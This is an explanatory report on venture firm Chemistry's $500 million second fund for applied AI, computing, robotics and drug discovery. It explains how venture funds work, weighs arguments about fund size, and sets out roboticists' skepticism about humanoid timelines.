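# Chemistry's $500 million venture fund for physical AI, robotics and drug discovery

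## The fund, the firm and how venture capital works

Chemistry is a venture capital firm in San Francisco. Such firms raise money from large investors, buy shares in young private companies and try to sell those shares years later at a much higher price. On November 30, 2026, Chemistry announced a second fund of $500 million, up from $350 million for its first in 2024. *Chemistry raises $500 million second fund to back physical AI, robotics* (Garfinkle, 2026), the *Fortune* article that broke the news, lists four fields that the partners, who run the firm and choose its investments, intend to back: applied AI, meaning products that use AI models for a particular job; computing, meaning the chips, data centers and software that run the models; physical AI and robotics; and biology, including drug discovery.

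The trade publication HedgeCo (2026), in *Chemistry, the Two-Year-Old Early-Stage Firm*, reported a planned portfolio of about 30 companies and checks of $5 million to $30 million. A check is the sum a fund puts into one company in one round of fundraising. One minimum check to each of 30 companies would total $150 million, and one maximum check to each would total $900 million. To stay within $500 million, the fund has to average less than about $17 million per company, including any follow-up checks. It could do that with a few large investments and many small ones, or with 30 medium ones.

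Chemistry has not published how it will divide the money among the four fields. Headlines emphasize robots and drug discovery because they are new for the firm, but HedgeCo described the second fund's approach as similar to that of the first, which invested mainly in software. Based on what is public, the second fund could also end up mostly in software.

### What "physical AI" covers

Physical AI is AI that senses and acts in the material world, chiefly through robots and vehicles. Unlike a chatbot, which takes in and produces text, a warehouse robot takes in camera images and moves an arm, and it has to cope with weight, friction and things that slip. Its mistakes can break goods or injure people.

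Investors use similar phrases for rather different things. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a much larger venture firm, raised $1.1 billion in August 2026. *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the fund as covering chips, memory, networking, storage, data centers, robotics and home AI appliances. Most of these are equipment that AI runs on, which Chemistry counts separately as computing. Only the robots, and perhaps some of the appliances, are physical AI in the narrower sense.

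Kristina Shen, one of Chemistry's three founders, told Garfinkle that she regards drug discovery as an extension of physical AI because wet labs, where people or machines handle chemicals, cells and tissues, connect models to the real world. A robot that runs such a lab would fit the narrow definition of physical AI, but much of what investors call AI drug discovery would not, because it consists of programs that propose molecules for chemists to make and test. The two fields also have different tests of success, because a robot has to do a job reliably at a tolerable cost and a drug has to work in patients.

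### The founders and the firm they started

Ethan Kurzweil came to Chemistry from Bessemer Venture Partners, Shen from Andreessen Horowitz and Mark Goldberg from Index Ventures. All three firms are long established and manage far more money than Chemistry does. According to Everything Startups' *Chemistry VC*, a profile in an investor database, Shen worked at Bessemer from 2013 to 2019 and was then a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz until 2024. The profile lists investments in ServiceTitan, Instructure, Gainsight and other companies for Shen; Twitch, Intercom and LinkedIn for Kurzweil; and Pilot and Figma for Goldberg. These companies are well known, but the list is weak evidence of individual skill because it doesn't distinguish partners who found and led a deal from those who joined it later or helped on it. Nearly all of the companies are software or internet businesses. Goldberg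 told Garfinkle that he had been investing for 11 years.

The three launched Chemistry in October 2024. *Chemistry, a new VC firm by Index, Bessemer, and a16z alums*, Techmeme's digest of a *Forbes* story, described the firm as an equal partnership focused on Series A startups. An equal partnership usually means the founders share profits and control evenly, whereas older firms often give senior partners more of both.

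A startup sells shares in successive rounds: a seed round when it may have little beyond a team and a prototype, a Series A when it has some sign that customers want the product, a Series B when it needs money to expand, and so on. Cooley, the law firm that advised on the first fund, described Chemistry in *Chemistry Announces $350 Million Debut Fund* (2024) as a firm that leads seed and Series A investments in software companies. The lead investor negotiates a round's price and terms with the founders, usually puts in the largest check and often takes a seat on the board.

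During the first fund, F4 Fund, another investor database, described Chemistry as seemingly less interested in "non-software, capital-intensive" companies. This was an inference from the firm's public site, and Chemistry had announced no such rule. Robot makers and wet labs are among the most capital-intensive startups, so the second fund's list of fields departs from how the firm first presented itself.

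The change in check sizes is harder to pin down. Venture Capital Archive lists checks of $2 million to $10 million, and Everything Startups lists $3 million to $20 million. But startups.gallery's *Top Startups Backed by Chemistry*, in a description from when the firm had only its $350 million fund, describes it as leading rounds from the first check through Series B, with commitments of up to $30 million. The $30 million ceiling and the willingness to invest later than Series A therefore predate the new fund. The $5 million minimum looks higher than before, if the databases are roughly right.

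The team remains small. According to HedgeCo, Chemistry promoted Bohan Lou to partner earlier in 2026, and Ayaan Momin joined the investing team in the fall. F4 Fund had earlier listed Lou as an investor and Ivory Tang as an entrepreneur in residence, a temporary post at a venture firm for someone who may go on to start or join a company. A small team can look after only so many companies, even if it has money to back more. The firm says it backed roughly 30 companies in its first two years. If the three founders had split them evenly, each would have taken on about five new companies a year while still looking after the earlier ones.

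### What the record shows about the money

A US venture fund can raise money privately if it files a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within 15 days of the first sale. Chemistry Ventures Fund I (2024), the legal entity behind the first fund, reported a first sale on October 11, 2024, and filed on October 24, two days after the public launch. By then it had sold its entire offering, $355.4 million of interests, to 74 investors, an average of $4.8 million each. In most funds, though, a few institutions supply most of the money and many individuals put in far less.

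The fund used one exemption that caps it at 100 owners and another that forbids advertising the offer publicly. In exchange, it has to disclose very little, which is why so much about a fund of this size stays private.

Two of the 74 investors are publicly known. Venture Capital Journal's *Chemistry Ventures launches $500m Fund II* names the Alaska Retirement Management Board, which oversees pension money for the state's public employees, and the Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association of America, a large provider of retirement income. Venture funds usually rely on investors like these because they can wait a decade for their money. They also tend to check a manager at length before committing, so their investment in a debut fund is some endorsement of the founders, though they made it in 2024 and were backing a software fund.

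Demand for that first fund was strong by the firm's account. Confluence VC Weekly, an industry newsletter, reported at the launch that the fund was twice oversubscribed. Taken literally, that means investors offered about $700 million for a $350 million fund. Outsiders can't easily check such figures, and investors lose no money on offers that a firm turns down.

The second fundraising was probably under way by July 2026. Everything Startups dates it to July 22, citing an SEC filing and a *Wall Street Journal* report that the $500 million fund was oversubscribed and would close soon, but this account is secondhand. If the date is right, Chemistry went back to investors about 21 months after the first sale in its debut fund, somewhat sooner than the more common two to three years. The partners may also have had much of the money well before the November announcement. Didymus (2026), in *Ex-Index,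 Bessemer, a16z partners see Chemistry fund size surge with $500m Fund*, wrote on December 2 that the firm had collected the full amount.

Chemistry has not said who invested in the second fund, or whether the Alaskan board and the teachers' association invested again. It has not disclosed the fees either. The figures below are typical of the industry, and Chemistry's may differ.

### How a venture fund works

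A venture fund is a partnership between limited partners (LPs), who supply nearly all the money but do not run the fund, and a general partner, which makes the decisions and bears the legal responsibility. Chemistry's first fund has the usual structure. Chemistry Ventures Fund I, L.P., a Delaware partnership, takes in the LPs' money. Its general partner is Chemistry Ventures GP I, LLC, whose managing directors are Goldberg, Kurzweil and Shen. FINTRX's adviser directory entry, *CHEMISTRY VENTURES MANAGEMENT, LLC*, lists a third company, Chemistry Ventures Management, LLC, as registered since December 20, 2024. A management company typically employs the staff and continues after any single fund ends. Each new fund is normally a separate partnership, so the LPs of one do not pay for the losses of another.

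An LP commits a set amount, say $10 million, and the firm requests portions of it as needed through capital calls, usually with about two weeks' notice. This keeps cash from sitting idle, and it means a "$500 million fund" is a set of binding commitments more than cash in the bank. In the first three or four years, the firm calls money mostly to invest in new companies, and later mostly to buy more shares in the ones that are doing well. The partnership has a planned life of about ten years, but extensions are common because companies now stay private for a long time.

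Part of each capital call pays the firm's management fee, which is commonly about 2% of commitments a year in the early years and falls afterward. At that rate, a $500 million fund pays $10 million a year at first, and fees might take 15% to 20% of commitments over its life. That would leave $400 million to $425 million to buy shares, unless the firm reinvests money from early sales. The Form D for Chemistry's first fund confirms that the general partner or an affiliate is entitled to a management fee but doesn't give the rate.

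When the fund finds a company it likes, the two sides agree on a valuation. Suppose a startup and a fund settle on $40 million as the value of the company before the new money goes in, the pre-money valuation, and the fund pays $10 million for newly issued shares. The company is then worth $50 million, the post-money valuation, and the fund owns

$$\frac{10}{40+10} = 20\%.$$

That percentage will shrink through dilution. At its Series B, the startup issues more shares to other investors. If the new investors end up with 20% of the enlarged company, each earlier shareholder keeps four-fifths of their previous percentage, so the fund falls from 20% to 16%. A further round that sells 15% takes it down to 13.6%. Dilution does no harm by itself when each round sets a higher price, since 16% of a company worth $200 million is worth more than 20% of one worth $50 million. But an early investor has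 to consider the percentage it will hold at the end. A fund can resist dilution by buying its share of each later round, so firms keep a good part of their money in reserve. Companies that need many large rounds, as makers of hardware and drugs often do, strain those reserves more than software companies that can soon cover their expenses from revenue.

The fund usually makes money for its LPs at an exit, when another company buys the startup or the startup's shares go on sale to the public, though it can sometimes sell its stake privately to another investor before then. If the startup in the example sold for $1 billion, the fund's 13.6% would bring in $136 million on a $10 million investment. If the startup sold for a low price, the fund would usually have a right to get its $10 million back before the founders and employees received anything. If the startup failed, there would usually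 be little or nothing to get back.

Proceeds go to the LPs first, until they have recovered what they paid in. The firm then takes a share of the profit, commonly 20%, called carry. If LPs pay in the whole $500 million and exits bring in $1.5 billion, the profit is $1 billion. The firm keeps $200 million of that, and the LPs receive $1.3 billion in total, or 2.6 times their money. The firm earns carry only if the fund makes a profit, but its management fee grows with the size of the fund however the companies perform. This is the main reason LPs watch how fast a firm's funds grow.

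LPs follow two ratios so they can judge a fund without waiting ten years. DPI is the cash a fund has paid out divided by the cash its LPs have paid in. TVPI adds the estimated value of the shares the fund still holds to the cash paid out, then divides by the same amount. A two-year-old fund will usually have a DPI near zero, while its TVPI depends on the prices other investors paid in recent rounds. A high TVPI at that age reflects estimated gains that LPs cannot yet spend and may never receive.

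Returns within a fund are very uneven because a fund can lose no more than it invested in a company, but there is no fixed limit on what it can gain. For example, a hypothetical $500 million fund might invest $13 million in each of 30 companies, or $390 million in all. Eighteen fail completely, eight return exactly what the fund put in ($104 million together), three return five times the investment ($195 million together), and one returns forty times ($520 million). That one company supplies 63% of the $819 million total. Without it, the fund's LPs would get back less than $300 million.

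Venture investors call a holding like that one a fund returner because its proceeds alone equal or exceed the size of the fund. The pattern explains why they tolerate so many failures, and why missing the best company can cost them more than backing several bad ones. It also affects what Chemistry means by "early stage." Shen told Garfinkle that two years ago she would have defined the term by funding round, as seed and Series A, but that she now asks whether a company can be a fund returner.

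## Four views of the fund's strategy

Shen's test, whether one company could return the whole fund, only makes sense if AI companies will become very large within the life of the fund. People who know the business disagree about that. Chemistry's partners think $500 million is the right amount for early investments in software, robots and biology. Other investors want early-stage funds to stay smaller, and the largest firms think winning companies need more money than a fund like this can supply. Several prominent roboticists expect useful general-purpose robots much later than investors do. Apart from the partners, only Garfinkle discussed Chemistry itself. The others discussed venture capital or robotics in general, so their arguments apply to this fund only as far as it does what they criticize.

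### The partners' case

The partners' strategy starts from Shen's claim, made to Garfinkle, that AI has made outcomes bigger than ever. The firm therefore asks how big a company could become and how early it can invest. Kevin Ryan, who runs the New York firm AlleyCorp and prefers much smaller checks, accepts at least part of this. He was chief executive of DoubleClick, an advertising company that sold for $1.1 billion in 2005. In *Kevin Ryan’s AlleyCorp raises new $335 million fund*, he told Garfinkle (2026) that today the same company would have stayed private for ten years and gone public at $10 billion. His example supports Shen's claim about size, but it also suggests that some of the extra value comes from waiting longer, and a venture fund has a limited time to wait.

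If outcomes are bigger, it makes sense to care less about the name of the round. A company raising its Series B with a chance of reaching $50 billion may be a better investment than a seed-stage company that could never be worth more than $300 million. But the new definition of "early-stage" gives the partners a lot of freedom. A startup already worth $1 billion would qualify if it might grow many times over, and most investors believe that about a company they are about to invest in. LPs will learn more about the strategy from the prices Chemistry pays than from the "early-stage" label.

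Shen expects "embodied AGI", roughly AI with the general abilities of a person and a body to use them. She told Garfinkle that such systems will take on physical labor and that the real question is how long this will take, not whether it will happen. Timing matters almost as much to a venture fund, because a startup it backs in 2029 would have around seven years to reach an exit before the fund's planned end. If capable robots take 15 years, the fund could lose the money it invested in them even if Shen is right about the technology.

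The fund could also profit before robots do, by selling its shares in a company at a high price to buyers, who sometimes pay for expected progress. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models that control robots, raised $600 million at a $5.6 billion valuation in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos-backed Physical Intelligence raises $600M to improve its AI robot brains* (2025). Its earliest investors had a large gain on paper, regardless of what its robots could do by then. An investor who relies on such gains has to sell while the enthusiasm lasts, which is hard to plan a decade ahead.

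Shen treats drug discovery as physical AI because it depends on the wet lab. When chemists make and test a molecule that a model proposed, their results show whether the prediction was right and can help train the next model. Investors are funding efforts to automate this step. Kevin Weil, a former head of science at OpenAI, raised $215 million for Warp Sciences at an $865 million valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Weil plans to build an automated American lab for drug chemistry that companies now send to China.

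A faster lab may not remove the main obstacle, however. Primack (2026), in *Formation raises $600 million to fix AI's biotech bottleneck*, writes that AI has so far been much better at discovering drugs than at developing them. Development includes trials in patients, which take years, and many promising molecules fail them. Even if Shen is right that labs are where models meet matter, drug startups could still take as long to succeed as they always have.

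Kurzweil told Garfinkle that the partners debated the fund's size and chose $500 million as a "Goldilocks" amount. With less, he said, they would have to turn down companies they wanted. With more, trying to invest all the money would conflict with earning a great early-stage return. Early rounds are only so large, so a firm with too much capital has to back more companies, pay higher prices or invest later, and each of these tends to lower the return per dollar.

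This explains why there should be some limit, but it doesn't show that it is $500 million. The partners backed roughly 30 companies in their first two years with a $350 million fund, and they plan to back about 30 again. The additional $150 million is $5 million per company before fees. That could pay for larger first stakes or for more follow-up investment, which robot makers and drug companies are likely to need. It could also cover higher prices for the same stakes.

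Mark Goldberg, the third founder, told Garfinkle that the shelf life of a good idea has never been shorter, a view that fits less easily with a ten-year fund. If he is right, a startup's first product could be obsolete before its Series B, while the fund may have to hold its shares until the mid-2030s. One possible answer is that early investors back a team more than an idea, and a good team can change its product. That works fairly well for software, but a robot maker that has built a production line, or a biotech company with one molecule in trials, can't change direction as cheaply. Goldberg's remark therefore supports early investment in applied AI more than in the fund's newer fields.

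Chemistry also has competitors of about the same size that specialize in those fields. Koetsier (2026) reported in *Infinite Demand For Robots* that Matter Venture Partners raised a $450 million second fund in October 2026 for physical AI and other difficult hardware. The firm invests in semiconductors, robotics, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing. Its founding partner Haomiao Huang, who worked on early controllable drones, compares the opportunity to chipmaking. A chip designer can do nearly all the work in software and send the design to a factory that reproduces it reliably. Huang thinks robots could do the same for other physical products, and he calls demand for such machines infinite. Even if demand were that large, robots would still have to become reliable and cheap enough to meet it.

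The two firms differ most in their connections. Matter's LPs include ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips; TSMC, which manufactures the chips; and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins. ASML and TSMC can judge a hardware startup's technology and might become its customers or suppliers. The two publicly known LPs in Chemistry's first fund manage retirement money and are less likely to help in these ways. In biology, Chemistry may compete with Dimension, a specialist in AI and biotech that was raising a $500 million second fund in late 2024, according to Semafor's *Venture firm Dimension raises $500M second fund to bridge software-biotech gap* (2024). Chemistry has the advantage of a wider range. If robotics investments disappoint, its partners can put most of the money into software, which they know best.

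### The case for smaller funds

Garfinkle raised the small-fund objection with the partners. She called $500 million an odd size, too small to be a megafund but a lot of money on which to earn, say, ten times for LPs. A tenfold return would be $5 billion, and few venture funds of any size have earned that multiple. Kurzweil answered that the size was "good to push us" and gave his Goldilocks argument. The ten-times figure was Garfinkle's, and the partners didn't adopt it as a target in the interview.

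Ryan explains the preference for small, early checks. He thinks about where the world will be in five to ten years and tries to invest before the answer is obvious, because once it is, the company "is worth $20 billion and it's too late." His example is psychedelic medicine, which he once doubted. He changed his mind after reading about it in 2018 and cofounded Transcend Therapeutics, a drug maker that sold for $1.2 billion in June 2026.

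This approach suits the size of ordinary early rounds. Ryan said that AlleyCorp had just invested in a company with $500,000 of revenue at a $25 million valuation. If that valuation includes the new money, a $5 million check, the smallest Chemistry plans to write, would buy 20% of the company. A $30 million check, the largest it plans, would exceed the company's entire valuation. A firm that needs to write checks that large has to look for companies that other investors have already noticed and bid up. LPs have another reason to prefer small funds, which is that the management fee grows with the fund.

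Ryan opposes Chemistry's fund less than this suggests. AlleyCorp's fund grew from $250 million in 2024 to $335 million in 2026, and he told Garfinkle that the next could reach $500 million or $600 million. With a fund that large, he would consider hiring two biotech investors and starting a biotech practice. He defines venture capital by check size and company stage, and says a firm can grow by adding fields or regions without changing its strategy. Chemistry is adding fields too, but it has not announced a separate practice for biology or robotics. The comparison is also imperfect because Ryan has cofounded many of his companies, and founders usually own a much larger share than an outside investor can buy.

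So Ryan would object more to Chemistry's $30 million checks than to the fund's $500 million size. The partners would probably reply, based on Shen's premise, that if AI companies become worth several times as much as earlier startups did, a larger fund writing larger checks can earn the same multiple as a small one used to. That holds only if the prices investors pay have risen more slowly than the companies' eventual values. If founders already set share prices to reflect those higher values, most of the gain will go to the founders.

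### The case for much larger funds

Managers of megafunds, which are venture funds of several billion dollars that usually invest at all stages, also expect bigger outcomes and conclude that $500 million is too little. Andreessen Horowitz is the most useful comparison because it recently raised money for some of the same areas. Its $1.1 billion hardware fund is smaller than a megafund, but the firm can also draw on its other funds.

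Andreessen Horowitz's *The Machine Age Fund* argues that suppliers of AI hardware, which typically expand by 20% to 30% a year at most, now need to grow by more than 100% to meet demand. A rack of AI computers that used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts now draws 100 to 250, and the firm expects a megawatt within three years. At that pace, nearly every part has to be redesigned, including the cooling and memory, and the startups doing this work need factories, suppliers and large customers early on. The firm offers them help from its sales, recruiting and marketing staff as well as money. It says hardware startups now make up more than 20% of the companies it considers, up from a small share.

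These figures come from a fundraising announcement and mostly concern data centers. They support investment in computing, one of Chemistry's four fields, but are little evidence of demand for robots. The size of recent robotics rounds is better evidence for the megafund view. Mind Robotics, which is developing robots for complex factory work, raised $115 million in its seed round and then $500 million, as much as Chemistry's whole fund, in a Series A that Andreessen Horowitz co-led.

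Rounds like this create two problems for a mid-sized investor. Suppose a fund owns 15% of a robot company that sells $500 million of new shares. To stay at 15%, the fund has to buy $75 million of them, which is two and a half times Chemistry's largest planned check. So it usually has to accept dilution. The larger problem is making the first investment. Mind Robotics' seed round was nearly four times Chemistry's maximum check, so Chemistry could have joined it but could hardly have led it. If the most promising robot companies raise seed rounds that big, their shares won't be cheap even for early investors.

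The partners can answer the first problem fairly well. An early fund doesn't have to pay for a company's growth if a megafund is willing to, and dilution does little harm when the price is rising. Chemistry and Andreessen Horowitz have both already invested in one such company, Atoms, which is run by Uber cofounder Travis Kalanick. Kurzweil's argument also counts against megafunds, since a firm with billions to invest may give little attention to a $5 million stake. Chemistry, by contrast, says in its startups.gallery profile that it puts the full weight of its team behind each investment, although its team is too small to offer the specialist staff that Andreessen Horowitz can.

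Their answer to the second problem is weaker. Not every robot company begins with $115 million, and one that sells a simple machine for one job may need far less. But Chemistry would have to find such companies before the larger firms did, or persuade founders to take a smaller check than they could get elsewhere.

### The case that robots will take longer

Investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in the first eleven months of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026). Much of this investment is based on the idea that robots will soon learn physical work the way chatbots learned language. Rodney Brooks and Ken Goldberg, two of the best-known roboticists in the United States, think this will take much longer than investors expect. Ken Goldberg teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and should not be confused with Chemistry's Mark Goldberg.

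Brooks started building humanoids at MIT in 1992, and companies he founded made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. He also has a commercial interest in the debate because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses. He says venture investors have asked him why they should fund it when humanoids will take over most human jobs within two years.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks starts with the reason for building humanoids, which is that a machine shaped like a person could take over existing jobs without anyone redesigning the workplace. That would work only if its hands were about as capable as a person's. Researchers have worked on robot hands for more than 60 years, but factories still mostly use suction cups or grippers with two parallel fingers. No one has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough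 for industrial use.

Many companies now hope to get around this with end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns to go from raw input to action without engineers designing the steps in between. When Brooks wrote, Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids largely on video of people doing ordinary tasks. Supporters point to speech recognition, image labeling and language models, where learning from huge amounts of data beat decades of careful engineering.

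Brooks replies that people gave those systems more help than the story suggests. Engineers split recorded speech into frequency bands before a network learned from it. Image networks have a built-in structure, partly inspired by the brains of cats and monkeys, that lets them recognize the same pattern anywhere in a picture. Language models receive text already divided into short pieces, each represented as a list of numbers. In each case, people already had good ways to capture the information that mattered, but they have no comparable technology to record a touch sensation, store it and play it back.

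He then argues that dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and force. In two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it, first normally and then after an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips. The first attempt takes seven seconds. In the second, she drops and fumbles matches and takes about four times as long. The videos show her movements but not the sensations that made the first attempt easy.

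Brooks also doubts that today's robots learn the right kind of thing. Most learn a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to the robot's next action. People seem to follow a plan made of smaller steps and use touch to adjust each one. Brooks thinks researchers still have to work out how a machine could learn such plans, and he expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

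Brooks also objects to humanoids on safety grounds. Today's humanoids use powerful motors to stay upright, and when one falls, its legs can swing hard enough to injure someone. Small ones seem safe, but a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has $2^3 = 8$ times the mass, and he estimates it needs at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size walking robot. Until someone solves this problem, he expects regulators to keep humanoids away from people, which would remove much of the reason for giving them a human shape.

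Readers of the essay raised good objections. One pointed out that skeptics had made much the same argument about language, that a machine could never master words without experience of the things they refer to. Brooks concedes that language models did far better without such experience than anyone expected. Another reader argued that a person who learned a skill with touch and then lost that sense tells us little about a machine that learns with other sensors from the start. Brooks replied that he objects only to training on ordinary video alone, not to using other sensors. His claim is therefore narrower than his essay's title, and companies could address it by collecting better data.

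Brooks was still critical in the summer of 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review of his old forecasts, he dismissed "physical AI" as a new name for robotics from people who don't understand it. He still expects that dexterous hands won't be generally available before 2030, and hopes they will be by 2040. He also wrote that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could find its way around almost any real American home, with its stairs and clutter.

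In August, Brooks added in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that even after the research succeeds, software often takes 20 years to spread widely, and hardware takes longer because someone has to build, deliver and maintain every copy. In 1987 he saw his first talk about a car driving itself on a freeway, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robot taxis. In 2026 Waymo was licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which he considers tiny next to all the cars in the city. When a reader asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people make the mistake of thinking so every time. His few examples don't settle the matter, but a fund that began in 1987 or even 2012 would have reached its planned end before robot taxis were a large business.

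Ken Goldberg accepts more of the investors' case than Brooks does. In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) agreed that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. Like Shen, he asked when, but his answer was much less encouraging. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large model of images and text. Robots need video paired with a record of the commands that moved the machine, which is scarcer, and the largest such dataset he knew of amounted to about one year.

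He considered three ways to get more:

- In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records every movement. In an interview with UC Berkeley News, which also ran as The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he pointed out that eight hours of this work gives only eight hours of data.
- Simulation can produce unlimited examples and works well for walking, flying and even backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because friction and small changes of shape are very hard to model, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass.
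- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it of people using their hands, but computers can't yet recover exact three-dimensional movements from flat images.

Goldberg prefers a fourth source, robots that already do paid work. Engineers can make a robot reliable enough to sell by combining learning with older methods based on physics and geometry. The robot then records data as it works, and that data improves it and helps it learn related tasks, so more customers buy it. He calls this a data flywheel. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a company he cofounded that sells package-sorting machines. Ambi had collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Goldberg has a stake in the approach he recommends, though Ambi's sales are some evidence that it works.

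His 100,000-year figure is a better measure of the gap's size than of the time needed to close it. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would record 10,000 years of data every year and reach his total in a decade. But much of that data would repeat the same few tasks, and a general-purpose robot needs variety. Someone would also have to find customers for 10,000 robots whose abilities are still limited.

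Goldberg's later statements make it hard to tell how fast the gap is closing. In September 2026 he told Scallan (2026), in *Combining cultures, from code to canvas*, that robotics had 10 to 100 years of data. That estimate was for the whole field, while the single year he gave in 2025 was for one dataset, and Ambi alone had 22 years in 2025. Even 100 years is only a thousandth of the data language models have. Goldberg also told Scallan that companies were growing impatient for revenue, and that each further gain in a robot's speed or success rate is harder than the last.

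More data may not be enough by itself, either. *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？* (2026), published by the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), is a Chinese translation of a talk Goldberg gave at ICRA, a major robotics conference. He estimated that Tesla had collected about 50 times as many miles of driving data as Waymo, yet Waymo's cars often did better on measures such as how rarely a person had to take over. He acknowledged that Waymo's laser sensors might explain some of this, but he also credited the conventional engineering in its software. He likes the recent idea of having a language model write a robot's control program, which engineers can read and check, instead of having a neural network move the robot directly.

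Companies that build robot models agree that data is scarce but are more hopeful about fixing the shortage. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence say that the internet has no free supply of robot actions and that the company has to create its own. They also say that its models can work in unfamiliar places and are starting to become good enough to deploy. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that a later model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task. This is a sign of the flexibility that skeptics say is missing, but customers would want a robot that finishes the task every time.

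How much these criticisms apply to Chemistry depends on which robotics companies it backs. Brooks expects to see plenty of specialized robots within 15 years, many with wheels and simple grippers, and Goldberg thinks narrow machines that earn money now are the best route to general ones later. Neither gives a reason to avoid a startup whose robots sort packages or move carts. Their arguments are strongest against a fund that pays high prices for shares in companies building general-purpose humanoids and needs to sell those shares within ten years. Shen's talk of embodied AGI suggests an interest in that kind of investment, but the partners have not said how much of the fund will go to it.

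### Where the views part

The four views come apart on five points:

1. What the first fund shows about the partners' ability to choose companies, and whether skill in software carries over to robots and biology.
2. Whether early stakes in AI companies are still cheap enough for investors to profit from bigger outcomes.
3. How much a $500 million fund has to earn to satisfy its LPs, and how many very large successes that would take.
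4. Whether robots that learn can do paid work reliably and cheaply enough within the life of the fund.
5. Whether AI makes drugs more likely to succeed in patients, or mainly helps companies find more candidates to test.

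## What the first fund's investments show

HedgeCo names ten of the roughly 30 companies that Chemistry has backed: Atoms, Granola, Decagon, Datacurve, Assort Health, Comfy, Serval, Proximal, Wafer and Yuzu Health. Most of the ten sell software. Atoms is the only one known to make robots, and none is known to develop drugs. The other 20 or so may include a biology company, but neither HedgeCo nor Garfinkle names one. The partners are therefore asking LPs to trust them to invest in robots and biology based on a record that is almost entirely in other fields.

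### The software companies

Applied AI is the largest group. Decagon makes AI agents that deal with a company's customers, Granola's software takes notes in meetings, Serval automates internal IT support, and Comfy makes a tool for producing images and video with AI models. Assort Health's agents answer phone calls for medical offices, and Yuzu Health automates the administration of health insurance. Assort Health and Yuzu Health work in health care, but they solve clerical problems, so a partner who invested in them would learn little about whether a molecule will work in patients.

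Wafer and Datacurve are closer to what Chemistry calls computing. Datacurve, which sells training data for models that write code, is the clearest example of the kind of investment the firm says it makes. Mark Goldberg led its $15 million Series A for Chemistry, according to McKay's *Datacurve Raises $15M Series A led by Chemistry*. StartupIntros (2025), a funding database, dates the round to October 1, 2025. Datacurve had previously raised only $2.7 million. It pays software engineers who complete its coding challenges, and had paid out $1 million by the time of the round, according to the University of Waterloo's *CS-led startup secures $17.7M to transform AI training data*. Mercor and Surge sell similar data, so Goldberg was choosing a small company in a field that already had strong competitors.

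F4 Fund's *Chemistry*, a profile based on the firm's own site, gives dates and roles for several other investments. The table lists these investments with Datacurve and Atoms.

| Company | Business | Round | Chemistry's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assort Health | Phone agents for medical offices | Series A, announced April 2025 | Took part |
| Datacurve | Training data for coding models | $15 million Series A, October 2025 | Led |
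| Didero | AI agents for purchasing and supply chains | $30 million Series A, February 2026 | Co-led |
| Noon | Design tool that writes code | $44 million, April 2026 | Led |
| Yuzu Health | Health insurance administration | $35 million Series A, April 2026 | Co-led with General Catalyst |
| Nova Intelligence | AI for companies that use SAP's business software | Series A, May 2026 | Led |
| Atoms | Industrial automation and delivery kitchens | $1.7 billion, July 2026 | Took part |

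When Chemistry announced its second fund, five of these seven investments were less than ten months old. A startup can't prove much in that time beyond some early sales, so even very good choices would be hard to recognize. The table also accounts for only part of the first fund's $350 million. The Datacurve, Didero, Noon and Yuzu rounds total $124 million, including money from other investors, so Chemistry's share of them is at most about 35% of the fund and probably much less.

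Databases are unreliable on the rest of the portfolio. Fundable's *Chemistry* lists 13 investments, five of them as lead investor, while Venture Capital Archive lists 24. NeuronFeed's *Chemistry* lists only Noon and labels its round a seed, while F4 Fund labels it a Series A. F4 Fund's profile also files Bridge, a payments company, under gaming. It includes Plaid, Twilio, PagerDuty and other companies that the partners backed at their previous firms, which adds a decade of other firms' investments to the record of a two-year-old fund.

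Decagon may be partly a case of this. Garfinkle includes it among the first fund's bets, while Venture Capital Archive lists it with Plaid, Twitch and PagerDuty in the founders' combined portfolio. Both can be right if Chemistry bought shares in a company one of the partners already knew from an earlier job. That could still be a good investment, but it would be weaker evidence that the new firm can find promising companies by itself. The doubt about Persona, which verifies people's identities online, is different. TeaserClub's *Chemistry Ventures* lists Chemistry as an investor in the company's 2025 Series D, well past the seed and Series A stages for which the firm raised its first fund.

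The partners also invested faster than they had planned. According to Venture Capital Archive, each of the three intended to make two or three investments a year, which would come to 12 to 18 over two years. The firm backed about 30 companies. Small seed checks or deals that junior colleagues found may account for some of the difference. If so, the partners gave their best-known choices far more attention than they gave the average company in the fund.

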